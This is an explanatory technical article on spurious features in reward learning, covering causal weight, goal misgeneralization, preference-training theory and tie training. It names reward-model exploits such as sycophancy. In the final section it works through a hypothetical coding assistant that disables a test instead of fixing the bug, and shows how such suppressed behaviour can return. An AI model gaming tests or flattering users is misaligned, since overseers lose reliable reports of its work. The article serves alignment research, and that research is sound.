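# Spurious features that correlate with low reward, carry little causal weight, and can re-enter a policy

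## Features, reward correlation and causal weight

In machine learning, a spurious feature is one that correlates with good or bad results in training without causing them. Much of the research concerns spurious features that correlate with high reward, since training pushes a system to rely on them. Others correlate with low reward and have little effect on the trained system's choices. These are perhaps mostly harmless, but a feature with no influence today can gain influence later, because the system may receive new inputs or its developers may train it further or correct the reward that shaped it. There is no settled name for features that combine a correlation with low reward and little causal weight. Evidence about them comes from work on reward models, the internals of neural networks, fine-tuning, and goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal that its designers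 did not intend.

A policy is a rule that maps inputs to probabilities of actions or, for a language model, of responses. A self-driving car's policy, for example, takes in camera images and puts out probabilities of steering, accelerating or braking. True reward is how good an action really is by the designers' standard, which for the car is safe and prompt driving. Nobody can compute true reward for every moment on the road, so training uses a score or a set of demonstrations as a substitute. A feature is any measurable property of an input, a response or the network's internal activity, such as a pedestrian in the road, the length of an answer or the strength of one pattern of activation.

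*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two policies learn to drive by copying a human driver. One policy's camera image includes the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other policy's image has the dashboard masked out. Both policies match the recorded driving closely, but on the road only the masked policy drives well, because the policy that sees the dashboard has learned to brake only when the light is already on. The light is a spurious feature because it correlates with braking at the right moment in the recordings, and so with true reward, but does not itself make driving safer. For the policy that brakes in response to it, the light is also a proxy feature, meaning a spurious feature that the policy has come to act on in place of what the designers intended. If another policy saw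 the light but ignored it, the light would still be spurious but would not be a proxy.

The example is invented, but de Haan and colleagues point to driving experiments in a near-photorealistic video game that show the same pattern. A policy that also saw the car's recent positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not. When driving, however, it covered only a little more than half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions on average, though the collision counts varied widely.

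### Three uses of "causal"

"Causal" can refer to what makes an action good, what affects a reward model's score, or what affects the policy. A feature can be causal in one of these senses but not another, so calling the pedestrian a causal feature and the light a non-causal one is ambiguous.

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study policies that learn from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. They split the features of a response into a causal part, which captures how useful the response is, and a spurious part. Their key assumption, invariance, is that human preferences don't change when only the spurious part does, so the correct weight on every spurious feature is zero. The companion blog post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, gives the example of choosing a hotel, where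 price, star rating, amenities and distance to the convention center make one hotel a better choice than another, but the street number does not.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines spurious features without requiring an intervention. A feature is spurious if, over some chosen set of responses, expected true reward does not depend on it given the prompt and all the other listed features. This definition is easier to apply to existing data. It is also more cautious about calling a feature spurious, since length may count as relevant because it correlates with true reward, even where it is partly a proxy for something else.

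True reward is often unavailable, so training uses a reward model, a network that has learned from human or AI preferences to score each response. "Causal" may then refer to a feature's effect on this score rather than on true reward. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) includes a diagram in which length and style directly affect the predicted reward but have no influence on true reward. *RATE* (2024) estimates the size of such effects by rewriting an answer to make it longer, or more positive in tone, with an instruction to change nothing else. Because the rewrites are imperfect, the method also rewrites the rewrites, which changes the estimates.

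A feature can correlate with reward without a learned reward depending on it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict reward in two Atari games that display the player's score. In Seaquest, the display changes at the moment of reward, and removing it made the network's predictions noisy. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, and removing it made no difference.

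A feature can also change the score without changing the policy. In a small grid world, Michaud and colleagues found that their reward network had learned to give reward whenever no goal block was visible, rather than when the agent had reached one. When they added a second goal, the network's outputs became badly wrong, but policies trained on those outputs still earned almost as much true reward as policies trained on the true reward itself.

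*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) compares the policies of two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one corridor. The first agent had trained only in mazes where the floor, grass or sand, indicated the pill's side. The second had trained on every combination of floor and side. In mazes where floor and pill still matched, both agents reached the pill about 99% of the time, so an observer could not have told them apart. When the experimenters moved the pill independently of the floor, the first agent found it about half the time, while the second still found it more than 99% of the time. When they set the floor instead, the first agent took the corridor that the floor indicated about 99% of the time, while the second took it about half the time.

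Causal weight, from here on, means only this: how much the policy's behaviour changes when someone changes the feature and nothing else. For a feature that is either present or absent, the measurement is a subtraction:

causal weight = (rate of an action with the feature) − (rate of the same action without it)

In the maze, with "go left" as the action, the floor's causal weight has a magnitude of about 0.98 for the matched-maze agent and about 0.01 for the other agent. The floor never determined true reward for either agent.

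### Four combinations

Reward correlation is the statistical association between a feature and reward over a stated set of episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task. It is easier to obtain than causal weight, but it depends on which episodes are in the set. Lamparth and colleagues make this point about a closely related regression measure, which depends jointly on the reward, the features and the distribution of responses. A correlation computed on a benchmark may not hold on the policy-induced distribution, meaning the inputs and responses that occur when the policy is acting.

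A single set of experiments comes close to filling a table of correlation against weight. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 500 factual questions, for which web search helps, and 500 maths problems, for which a Python interpreter helps. In each training run they attached a meaningless tag to one half of the data. Afterwards they gave the model test questions with and without the tag and counted its tool calls. Accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75% over training and stayed at 45–50% on the maths, so a tag on factual questions went along with higher reward and a tag on maths problems with lower. (That inference comes from the accuracies; Yang and colleagues did not set out to measure reward correlation.)

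| | High causal weight | Low causal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reward correlation | A web-index tag on factual questions. Adding it to maths problems raised needless searches by up to 39 percentage points. | A Python-notebook header on factual questions. Adding it to maths problems raised searches by at most 3.5 points. |
| Negative reward correlation | Lava tiles in a grid maze. Stepping on one ends badly, and a competent agent changes its path to go around them. | The same notebook header on maths problems. Adding it to factual questions changed Python calls by −0.3 points. |

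The notebook header is a useful example because it correlated with high reward in one run and low reward in the other, yet the policy's tool calls barely depended on it in either. Yang and colleagues trained each condition once, so the small numbers can be read only as "near zero". They also counted only tool calls, so the header might have affected something they didn't measure.

The lava example is an illustration by Déletang and colleagues, not an experiment. Stepping on lava really is bad, so lava is not a spurious feature. A floor colour that happened to surround the lava in training would be spurious, and a policy might learn to avoid it too.

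The cell for negative correlation and low weight gets little attention because its features are easy to overlook. People looking for problems in a trained policy tend to start with what training rewarded. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) expresses this as a heuristic that, other things equal, policies are more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. The heuristic gives no reason to look for a feature that correlates with low reward. Examining what the policy's choices depend on will not reveal the feature either, because adding or removing it does not change those choices.

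A feature can correlate negatively with reward without the policy having learned to avoid it. If the policy had learned to avoid it, the feature would have a high causal weight, as lava does for the agent that walks around it. The model showed no sign of avoiding the notebook header. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had never learned to use Python well on the maths problems, so there was no learned behaviour to associate with the header.

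The sign of the correlation also depends partly on how the feature is coded. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) codes every attribute of an answer as +1 or −1. Swapping the labels, so that +1 marks the feature's absence, turns a negative correlation into a positive one of the same size without changing the policy. "Avoids long answers" and "favours short answers" describe the same behaviour, so a policy can use a feature by avoiding it.

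In the simplified policies that Moya and colleagues analyse, the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ·φ), where φ lists the response's features and θ their coefficients. If two responses differ only by one unit of a feature with coefficient θᵢ, the odds of the policy producing the one with more of it rather than the other are exp(θᵢ) to 1. A negative coefficient therefore makes the response with more of the feature less likely. Recoding a feature as its opposite flips the coefficient's sign but not its size, and a coefficient of zero stays zero however the feature is coded. "High" and "low" in the table therefore refer to the coefficient's size, regardless of its sign.

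### A correlation that difficulty produces

A feature can correlate quite strongly with failure without causing it. Suppose a coding assistant attempts 1,000 tasks, 300 hard and 700 easy, and the feature is a deprecation warning in the log. Old code produces more warnings and also makes tasks harder, so the warning appears in 180 of the hard tasks and only 20 of the easy ones. The assistant succeeds on 20% of hard tasks and 90% of easy ones, whether or not the warning appears.

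| Tasks | With the warning | Successes | Without the warning | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 180 | 36 | 120 | 24 |
| Easy | 20 | 18 | 680 | 612 |
| All | 200 | 54 (27%) | 800 | 636 (79.5%) |

Overall, the success rate is 52.5 percentage points lower when the warning appears. The share of episodes with both the warning and success is 0.054, which is 0.084 below the share expected if the two were independent (0.2 × 0.69 = 0.138). Dividing −0.084 by the product of the two standard deviations, 0.40 and about 0.46, gives a correlation of about −0.45. The success rate is 20% on hard tasks and 90% on easy ones, with or without the warning, so the correlation within each group is zero. If the analyst had coded the warning's absence instead, the overall correlation would have been about +0.45.

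These counts don't measure the warning's causal weight. The assistant might respond to a warning by taking quite different steps that succeed just as often. Measuring the causal weight requires inserting the warning into tasks that lack it, or deleting it from tasks that have it, and comparing what the assistant does.

It is often hard to tell whether a real feature causes low reward or only correlates with it. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that on a standard set of mathematics problems, language models' wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens (word fragments) and their right answers fewer than 3,000. The study leaves unclear whether harder problems simply draw longer answers or length itself introduces errors. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) also finds that harder problems draw longer reasoning, but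 among problems of similar difficulty, correct answers are still typically shorter. Difficulty therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the negative correlation between length and success.

### Re-entry

A feature re-enters a policy when its causal weight rises from near zero to a level that changes behaviour. This can happen in three ways.

A feature's causal weight can rise even when the network's parameters stay fixed, because the weight is an average over a set of inputs, and new inputs can reveal a dependence that the old ones did not. In *Bad Habits* (2023), agents that slid on ice away from their usual paths could no longer choose the correct goal. Further training can also raise the weight directly. Moya and colleagues show that if preferred and rejected responses differ on average in a spurious feature, the first training step already moves the policy's coefficient on that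 feature, in proportion to the difference. A changed reward can also make a different feature worth acting on. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length in training a small language model, its answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither of these last two changes appeared without the penalty. The result suggests that causal weight rose, but the study tracked how much confidence the answers expressed and did not measure causal weight.

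## Why trained policies pick up proxy features

A policy can learn to act on a proxy feature even when the reward was correct in every training episode. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. The game keeps generating new levels, so the agent can't memorize a route, but in the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

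In training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward, so the reward didn't favour either. The agent might instead have learned to head for the wall, but follow-up experiments supported "go right". The agent's critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward but doesn't choose actions, learned a different proxy, based on location.

Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made the agent miss it far less often at test, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. Even the agent that had only seen the coin at the end of levels collected it somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin's causal weight was low but probably not zero.

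### Goal misgeneralization

The CoinRun agent's failure is a case of goal misgeneralization, which Langosco and colleagues define formally by comparing two explanations of the agent's behaviour. The first treats the agent as an optimizer of some reward function and averages over many candidate functions. The second treats it as a mechanism without a goal and averages over many candidate policies. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns low reward at test time but its behaviour is more probable under the first explanation than under the second. Applying the definition requires choosing prior probabilities for the candidates, and the calculation is usually intractable, though the researchers carried it out in a small grid world.

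"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives two necessary conditions for an agent to competently pursue the wrong goal at test. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not at test. In CoinRun the designers built in the correlation, but a policy's own habits can also create one (policy confounding). The two conditions are easy to meet, but they don't guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy. That depends on which goal is easier to learn, and a proxy may be easier because it uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

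A policy can learn to rely on a proxy feature even when the feature correlates imperfectly with reward. In a maze game, an agent that always found cheese in the top right corner learned to go to that corner. When the researchers scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had followed colour over shape. The training reward didn't favour either feature. If the designers had wanted the agent to reach yellow objects, the same behaviour would have counted as a success.

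### Rewards that fit the preferences and still mislead

In CoinRun, the policy learned a proxy even though the reward was correct. When developers learn the reward from preferences, the reward itself can pick up a proxy before the policy is trained. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of robot trajectories, trained a network to predict the labels, and then trained a policy on that network's scores.

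| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the failing policy scored higher on the learned reward than the successful policy did, so weak optimization did not cause the failures.

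In the feeding task, the true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward used the signed difference, which is positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other. Nearly all the recorded trajectories approached from the front, where the two measures agree. A policy that optimized the signed difference moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The held-out pairs couldn't reveal the error because they came from the same trajectories as the training pairs, and few of those trajectories went where the new policy did.

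Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. In the reaching task, joint angles and joint speeds affect the true reward only through the arm's distance from the target and a penalty on effort. When Tien and colleagues removed those inputs from the reward network, the resulting policy improved drastically, and performance declined almost linearly as they added more of them back. With the extra inputs, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Reward models for language models have comparable problems. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* lists long answers, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the features these models exploit.

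### A linear model of preference training

These experiments leave open whether more data would have solved the problem. Moya and colleagues argue that in preference training it usually would not. Their theory gives the policy a utility function, which scores each response by a weighted sum of its features:

u = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

As before, φ stands for the response's features and θ for their weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's. In RLHF, the pairs first train a reward model, so the theory applies to that model's weights.

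For a given pair, let Δφ be the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's, and let θ̃ be the change in the weights since training began. The pair's margin is m = β(θ̃·Δφ), where β is a constant that controls how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. The margin measures how much training has moved the policy towards the preferred response. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

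- Utility is linear in a fixed set of features, and training changes only their weights.
- Preferences depend on causal features alone (the invariance assumption).
- There is unlimited data from the training distribution, so sampling error plays no part.
- No feature's difference is an exact linear combination of the others' differences.
- Margins stay well below 1 for nearly all pairs, so training changes the policy only modestly.

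Under these assumptions, training leaves nonzero weight on spurious features in all but exceptional cases if preferred and rejected responses differ on average in a spurious feature, or if their differences in spurious features correlate with their differences in causal ones.

### Why the spurious weight persists

The loss for one pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The loss does not distinguish causal features from spurious ones, so a spurious feature that is more common in preferred responses starts gaining weight at the first training step.

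Later training could in principle remove that weight, but it usually doesn't. For small margins, the loss is approximately (m − 2)²/8 plus a constant, which is lowest when every pair has a margin of exactly 2. Training therefore favours weights that give all pairs the same margin. True value alone can't do this, because the better response is sometimes much better and sometimes only slightly better. A spurious feature that usually goes along with the better response can lower the loss by adding margin to the close pairs.

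Suppose there is one causal feature, true value, and one spurious feature, length. In half the pairs the preferred response is ahead by 1 unit of true value, and in the other half by 3. Whatever the gap, the preferred response is one unit longer in 80% of pairs and one unit shorter in 20%. Training settles where two equations hold:

Σcc θc + Σcs θs = 2μc/β

Σcs θc + Σss θs = 2μs/β

Here θc and θs are the changes in the weights on true value and length, each μ is an average difference, and each Σ is an average product of two differences. In the example, μc = 2, μs = 0.6, Σcc = 5, Σss = 1 and Σcs = 1.2, which gives θc ≈ 0.72/β and θs ≈ 0.34/β. Length gets nearly half as much weight as true value, even though it never influenced any preference. If the preferred response were ahead by 2 units of true value in every pair, length would get no weight, because true value alone would give every pair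 the same margin.

(With error-free labels, the margins in this example average about 1.6, which is too large for the approximation to be accurate. If annotators make mistakes at the same rate on every pair, both weights shrink equally. The margins can then be small enough, and the ratio between the weights stays the same.)

Solving the two equations for the spurious weight gives:

θs = (2/β) × (Σcc μs − Σcs μc) / (Σcc Σss − Σcs²)

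Moya and colleagues call the part that depends on μs mean bias and the part that depends on μc correlation leakage. Leakage can occur without mean bias. Suppose the preferred response is one unit longer whenever the gap in true value is 3, and one unit shorter whenever the gap is 1. Preferred and rejected responses are then equally long on average. But a weight of 1/β on true value and −1/β on length gives every pair a margin of exactly 2 (3 − 1 in one case, 1 + 1 in the other), so training converges to these weights. Balancing average length would not prevent this. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which describes a way to cancel mean bias in style, acknowledges the same limitation.

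The weight on length in that example is negative, so the policy avoids long responses. Mean bias can also produce a negative weight if a feature is more common in rejected responses. On this theory, the policy should usually learn to avoid, rather than ignore, a feature that correlates with low reward.

### An exception, and what happens at deployment

The theorem's exceptions occur when mean bias and leakage cancel exactly. One such case involves the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human preferences in which the probability of choosing the better response rises with the gap in true value. If annotators follow this model exactly and attend only to true value, the spurious weight settles at zero. They choose almost at random between responses close in true value, so those pairs don't need extra margin.

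Even then, the policy can rely on spurious features for a while. Moya and colleagues simulated annotators of this kind, with correlated causal and spurious features. The spurious weights overshot the level that the equations predict and then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 training steps. Accurate preferences will often leave a policy with spurious weights, although the theorem doesn't show that they always do. Stopping training early may also leave spurious weight that a longer run would have removed.

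A spurious weight does no harm while the correlation holds. If the average difference in a spurious feature changes from μs to μs′ at deployment and the causal averages stay the same, the training objective changes by about (β/2)θs(μs′ − μs). The policy does worse when this change is negative. Even if the correlation just disappears, the spurious feature adds noise to the policy's choices.

More data doesn't remove the risk. The policy's shortfall at deployment has two parts. One is estimation error, which falls as the number of pairs grows. The other comes from the change in the correlations, and it stays, because further pairs from the same distribution only bring the weights closer to the same wrong values. (This result needs further assumptions, including limits on the size of features and weights and on how much more the features vary at deployment than in training.)

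Preference data from language models may introduce additional correlations. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares DPO on responses from a single pair of models with DPO on responses from a larger pool. With the single pair, the policy's margins and accuracy on the training preferences rose without a corresponding improvement in performance, probably because the two models' responses differed systematically in ways unrelated to the intended preference. This is indirect evidence for the theory.

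### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data without changing the loss function. A tie is a pair of responses with equal true value. Its label is balanced, either by flipping a coin to choose the preferred response or by including the pair twice, once in each order.

Random labels on ties shrink the policy's weights on spurious features toward zero, because the loss is convex. Suppose the policy favours long responses, so that the longer response in a tie has a margin of 1. A label favouring the longer response pushes the length weight up with a force proportional to 1 − σ(1), or about 0.27, while a label favouring the shorter one pushes it down with a force proportional to σ(1), or about 0.73. Over many ties the weight falls, and the net push approaches zero as the margin does. Ties don't push on the causal weights directly, because the two responses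 have the same causal features.

How far the spurious weights fall depends on the share of ties and on how strongly the tied responses differ in spurious features. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs, and let r be the variance of the spurious differences in ties divided by their variance in ordinary pairs. In the simplest case, where all spurious features vary equally, the spurious weights shrink to at most this fraction of their former size:

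α / (α + (1 − α)r)

With 30% ties, the fraction is 0.32 when r = 5 and 0.70 when r = 1, so ties between similar responses have much less effect. Simulations of linear policies with r = 5 matched the formula.

The proof also requires that adding ties doesn't increase the combined effect of mean bias and leakage. This is true if the spurious features don't correlate with the causal ones, but otherwise it is an assumption. The training data must also keep some ordinary pairs, since ties don't show what makes a response better.

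*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) examines how much individual ties contribute. The average push from a balanced tie is (β/2)·tanh(m/2)·d, where d is the difference in spurious features. If the policy is indifferent between the two responses, m is zero and the tie has no effect. A tie whose responses differ only in a feature the policy ignores therefore does nothing at first, and would push back only if other data began to give that feature weight. A tie can also increase overall reliance on spurious features, because when it changes one weight, training on the ordinary pairs readjusts the others. Choosing ties by margin or predicted effect reduced this reliance about as much as choosing them at random, but needed fewer ties.

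A more direct remedy is to train on pairs in which the better response has less of the spurious feature. Each such pair reduces the feature's weight more than a tie does, especially when that weight is small. But developers can build these pairs only for features they can name, and suppressing one feature may shift the policy's reliance to another (reward bias substitution). Training on these pairs also keeps lowering the weight after it reaches zero, so too many of them can make the policy averse to a feature that should not matter. Ties can reduce the weight on features that nobody has identified, if some of the tied responses differ in them.

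### Tests on neural networks

The theory might not carry over to neural networks, which have no fixed list of features with one weight each. Moya and colleagues tested a small network whose inputs were a nonlinear mixture of causal and spurious features. After training on ordinary pairs, it chose the better option only about 25% of the time when the correlations were reversed, well below chance, so the spurious features were often outweighing the causal ones. Accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy with reversed correlations rose to about 70% once the training set reached 32,000 pairs, and accuracy on the original distribution held up. With small training sets, ties made little difference.

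The researchers also fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between two hotels, as in the earlier example. In training, spurious details such as lobby size and number of employees had a 0.99 correlation with true value. The researchers then tested the model with these correlations intact, removed and reversed. They also trained some versions of the model on ties, which were pairs of hotels with nearly equal value that differed either strongly or slightly in the spurious details.

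| Training data | Correlations intact | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties, slight spurious contrast | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties, strong spurious contrast | 92% | 83% | 87% |

With strong-contrast ties, the model did better when the correlations were reversed than when they were removed. A small remaining weight on the spurious details could explain this. When the correlations are reversed, the effect of these details opposes true value in proportion to it, which reduces the margin without changing the choice. Their effect is random when the correlations are removed, so it can make the model choose wrongly when the decision is close.

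The models trained on ties also saw more data in total, but that probably doesn't explain the gain, because extra ordinary pairs hadn't helped the small network and the two kinds of ties gave different results with the same amount of data. It is less clear how many ties the language model needed. The paper gives the share of ordinary pairs as 0.3, which would make 70% of the data ties, but the researchers elsewhere describe adding 30% ties. The hotels were synthetic and the language model was very small, so the test shows that the method can work on a language model, but not how well it would reduce a problem like sycophancy in a deployed assistant.

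### Judging equal value

The main practical difficulty with tie training is knowing when two responses are equally good. In an online discussion of the method, one commenter suggested that weakening a correlation by changing the dataset was a kind of cheating, and asked how the method could separate "looks good to a fallible judge" from "is good". The researchers replied that it could if developers had pairs of responses that were equally good but differed in how good they looked. They conceded that such pairs might be hard to collect and that tie training doesn't help collect them.

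Another commenter described a situation that may be more typical. Nobody has direct access to true value, and developers label most data with a quick judgement, but a slower, more careful judgement tracks true value better. Developers could use the careful judgement to find ties and so reduce the policy's reliance on whatever misleads the quick one. The researchers agreed, and added that the method can't take a policy beyond the best judgement available. If the careful judge also mistakes confidence for quality, the judge may call a tie between a confident answer and a hesitant one when the hesitant one is better. Balanced labels would then teach the policy to treat the two as equal.

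Ties don't have to be exact, however. Near-ties also worked in the experiments on neural networks. Picking a winner between two nearly equal responses might be riskier than calling them a tie, because a judge with even a slight bias towards longer answers would tend to pick the longer one. The resulting labels would increase the weight on length.

### Which of two correlated features wins

If two features always occur together in training, the linear theory can't determine how the weight is split between them. One feature's difference is then an exact multiple of the other's, which violates the theorem's assumptions, and many combinations of weights fit the data equally well. In CoinRun, for example, moving right and moving towards the coin were the same thing in every training level.

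In 2026, researchers tested which feature a model relies on in such cases. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to sort passages into two classes that differed in two features. For example, one class contained code with Spanish text and the other contained English prose. They then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and on code with English text, which each combined one feature from each class. It sorted them by language rather than by the presence of code. They ran 1,326 such comparisons among 37 features.

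A single number for each feature, its strength, predicted most of the results. If A and B are two features with strengths sA and sB, then on passages where they disagree:

average log-odds of following A over B ≈ sA − sB

The difference between two features' strengths predicts which one wins, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts the result of their game. When the researchers estimated the strengths without a given pair of features and then predicted that pair's winner, they were right 92.4% of the time. For probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained on a network's internal activations, the figure was 96.5%.

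The strongest features included language and leetspeak (writing that replaces letters with digits), which are visible throughout a passage. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect sycophancy may therefore learn a conspicuous surface feature instead if every sycophantic training example has it. In a larger 27-billion-parameter model, harmfulness was relatively stronger, but the pattern mostly held.

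A feature's strength depends on the training method as well as on the feature itself. For probes, strength closely followed how much the feature changed the network's average activations. That relationship was weaker for fine-tuned classifiers, and feature strengths in probes correlated only weakly with those in fine-tuned classifiers. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned classifier towards it but hardly affected a probe.

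Some results don't fit a single rating for each feature. Fine-tuning produced a classifier that followed mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but one that followed confidence when the pairing was reversed.

These findings are preliminary. A person designed the experiments, but AI systems did most of the work, and the write-up gives about an 80% chance that the overall account is right. Almost all the contests involved classifiers, which label text but don't act. Strengths under reward-model and DPO training were fairly similar to those under ordinary fine-tuning, but the researchers did not test reinforcement learning.

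## Why a feature can correlate with low reward and still go unused

A feature's correlation with reward usually comes from many episodes, in which both the situations and the actions differ. Much of the correlation can then come from situations the policy did not choose, and training gives the policy no reason to react to that part. In the linear theory of preference training, a policy usually does learn to avoid a feature that correlates with low reward, but that theory compares two responses to the same prompt, so the situation does not vary.

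### The push on a feature's weight

Consider a policy that meets a state s (its current situation), chooses an action a and receives a reward r(s,a). Each action has features φᵢ(s,a) with weights θᵢ, and the policy is a softmax, as in Moya and colleagues' simplified policies:

π(a|s) = exp(θ₁φ₁(s,a) + θ₂φ₂(s,a) + …) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the sum of the same exponential over all the actions available in s, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

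Policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, moves each weight in the direction that raises expected reward, J(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) r(s,a). The weights affect J only through the probabilities, which change as follows:

∂π(a|s)/∂θᵢ = π(a|s) × [φᵢ(s,a) − φ̄ᵢ(s)]

Here φ̄ᵢ(s) is the feature's average over the policy's own choices in that state. Raising the weight makes an action more likely if it has more of the feature than this average, and less likely if it has less. Multiplying by the reward and summing over actions gives the push on the weight:

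∂J(s)/∂θᵢ = E[φᵢr] − E[φᵢ]E[r] = Cov(φᵢ, r | s)

The push is therefore the covariance between the feature and reward across the actions that the policy might take in one state. Over many states, the total push is the average of these covariances. (If actions have later consequences, r becomes the expected sum of later rewards, and each state counts in proportion to how often the policy reaches it.)

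The covariance that an analyst would compute from a log of episodes is larger or smaller than this, because it has two parts:

covariance across episodes = average covariance within states + covariance between the states' averages

Only the first part pushes on the weight.

### Features that mark hard situations

A deprecation warning is in the coding assistant's log whatever the assistant does next, so the feature has the same value for every action. Its covariance with reward within a state is therefore zero, and the entire covariance of −0.084 in the earlier example of 1,000 tasks comes from differences between tasks.

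The weight on such a feature also has no effect on behaviour. The factor exp(θᵢφᵢ) appears in the numerator for every action and in every term of Z(s), so it cancels. So in a linear softmax policy, a feature that only marks hard situations has a causal weight of exactly zero, however strongly it correlates with failure.

The same cancellation occurs in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models on problems with checkable answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If something in the prompt lowers every response's reward equally, subtracting the mean removes the effect. If all the responses fail, every reward equals the mean and the prompt provides no training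 signal. The hardest prompts may therefore contribute most to a feature's correlation with failure but nothing to training.

Neural networks depart from this result because they can combine a marker with an action. "The warning is present and the assistant reads the changelog first" is a feature that varies between actions. How training changes its weight depends on whether reading the changelog raises reward when the warning is present, not on how often tasks with warnings fail.

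A marker can gain influence even when it makes no difference to whether an action helps. Suppose reading the changelog helps equally with or without a warning. Training still raises the weight on the feature that combines the warning with reading the changelog, along with the weight on reading changelogs in general, so the assistant reads the changelog somewhat more reliably when it sees a warning.

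Networks also use the same parameters in many states, so training in one state can change behaviour in another. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) report a possible example in *Correlation or Causation*. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on ordinary maths problems, then tested it on 500 problems with and without irrelevant conditions, such as "a = 7 and b = −5" in a question that involves neither letter. Before training, the irrelevant conditions reduced accuracy by 39% relative to the plain problems; after 2,000 training steps, they reduced it by about 17%. GPT-4.1-mini generated these conditions for the test, so the trained model probably learned to disregard them from training on other material.

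Fu and colleagues also counted the tasks on which the model's answer depended on its written reasoning and was not swayed by a misleading hint. Across checkpoints from two training runs, increases in this count tended to go with smaller losses from irrelevant conditions (correlation −0.68, p = 0.065), though with so few checkpoints this result is only suggestive.

### Avoidance can look like disuse

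A feature tied to an action does get a push. Suppose the coding assistant can either fix a bug, which earns 1, or disable the test that exposes the bug, which earns 0. It disables the test with probability p. Let φ be 1 for disabling the test and 0 for fixing the bug. The product φr is always zero, the average of φ is p and the average of r is 1 − p, so the push is:

Cov(φ, r) = 0 − p(1 − p) = −p(1 − p)

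| Probability of disabling the test | Push on the weight | Correlation with reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −1 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | −1 | −2.2 |
| 1% | −0.0099 | −1 | −4.6 |

(The weights in the last column assume that no other feature separates the two actions.)

Training pushes less against a behaviour as it becomes rare, because the policy seldom produces it and so seldom gets the low reward. The correlation stays at −1, since dividing by the standard deviations removes the effect of rarity. A strong negative correlation therefore doesn't show that training is still pushing hard against a feature.

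If the developers swap the two rewards, the gradient becomes +p(1 − p), which is only 0.0099 when p is 1%. The behaviour therefore returns slowly at first. With small steps along this gradient, going from 1% to 10% takes about seven times as long as going from 10% to 50%. Real networks may relearn a suppressed behaviour at a quite different rate.

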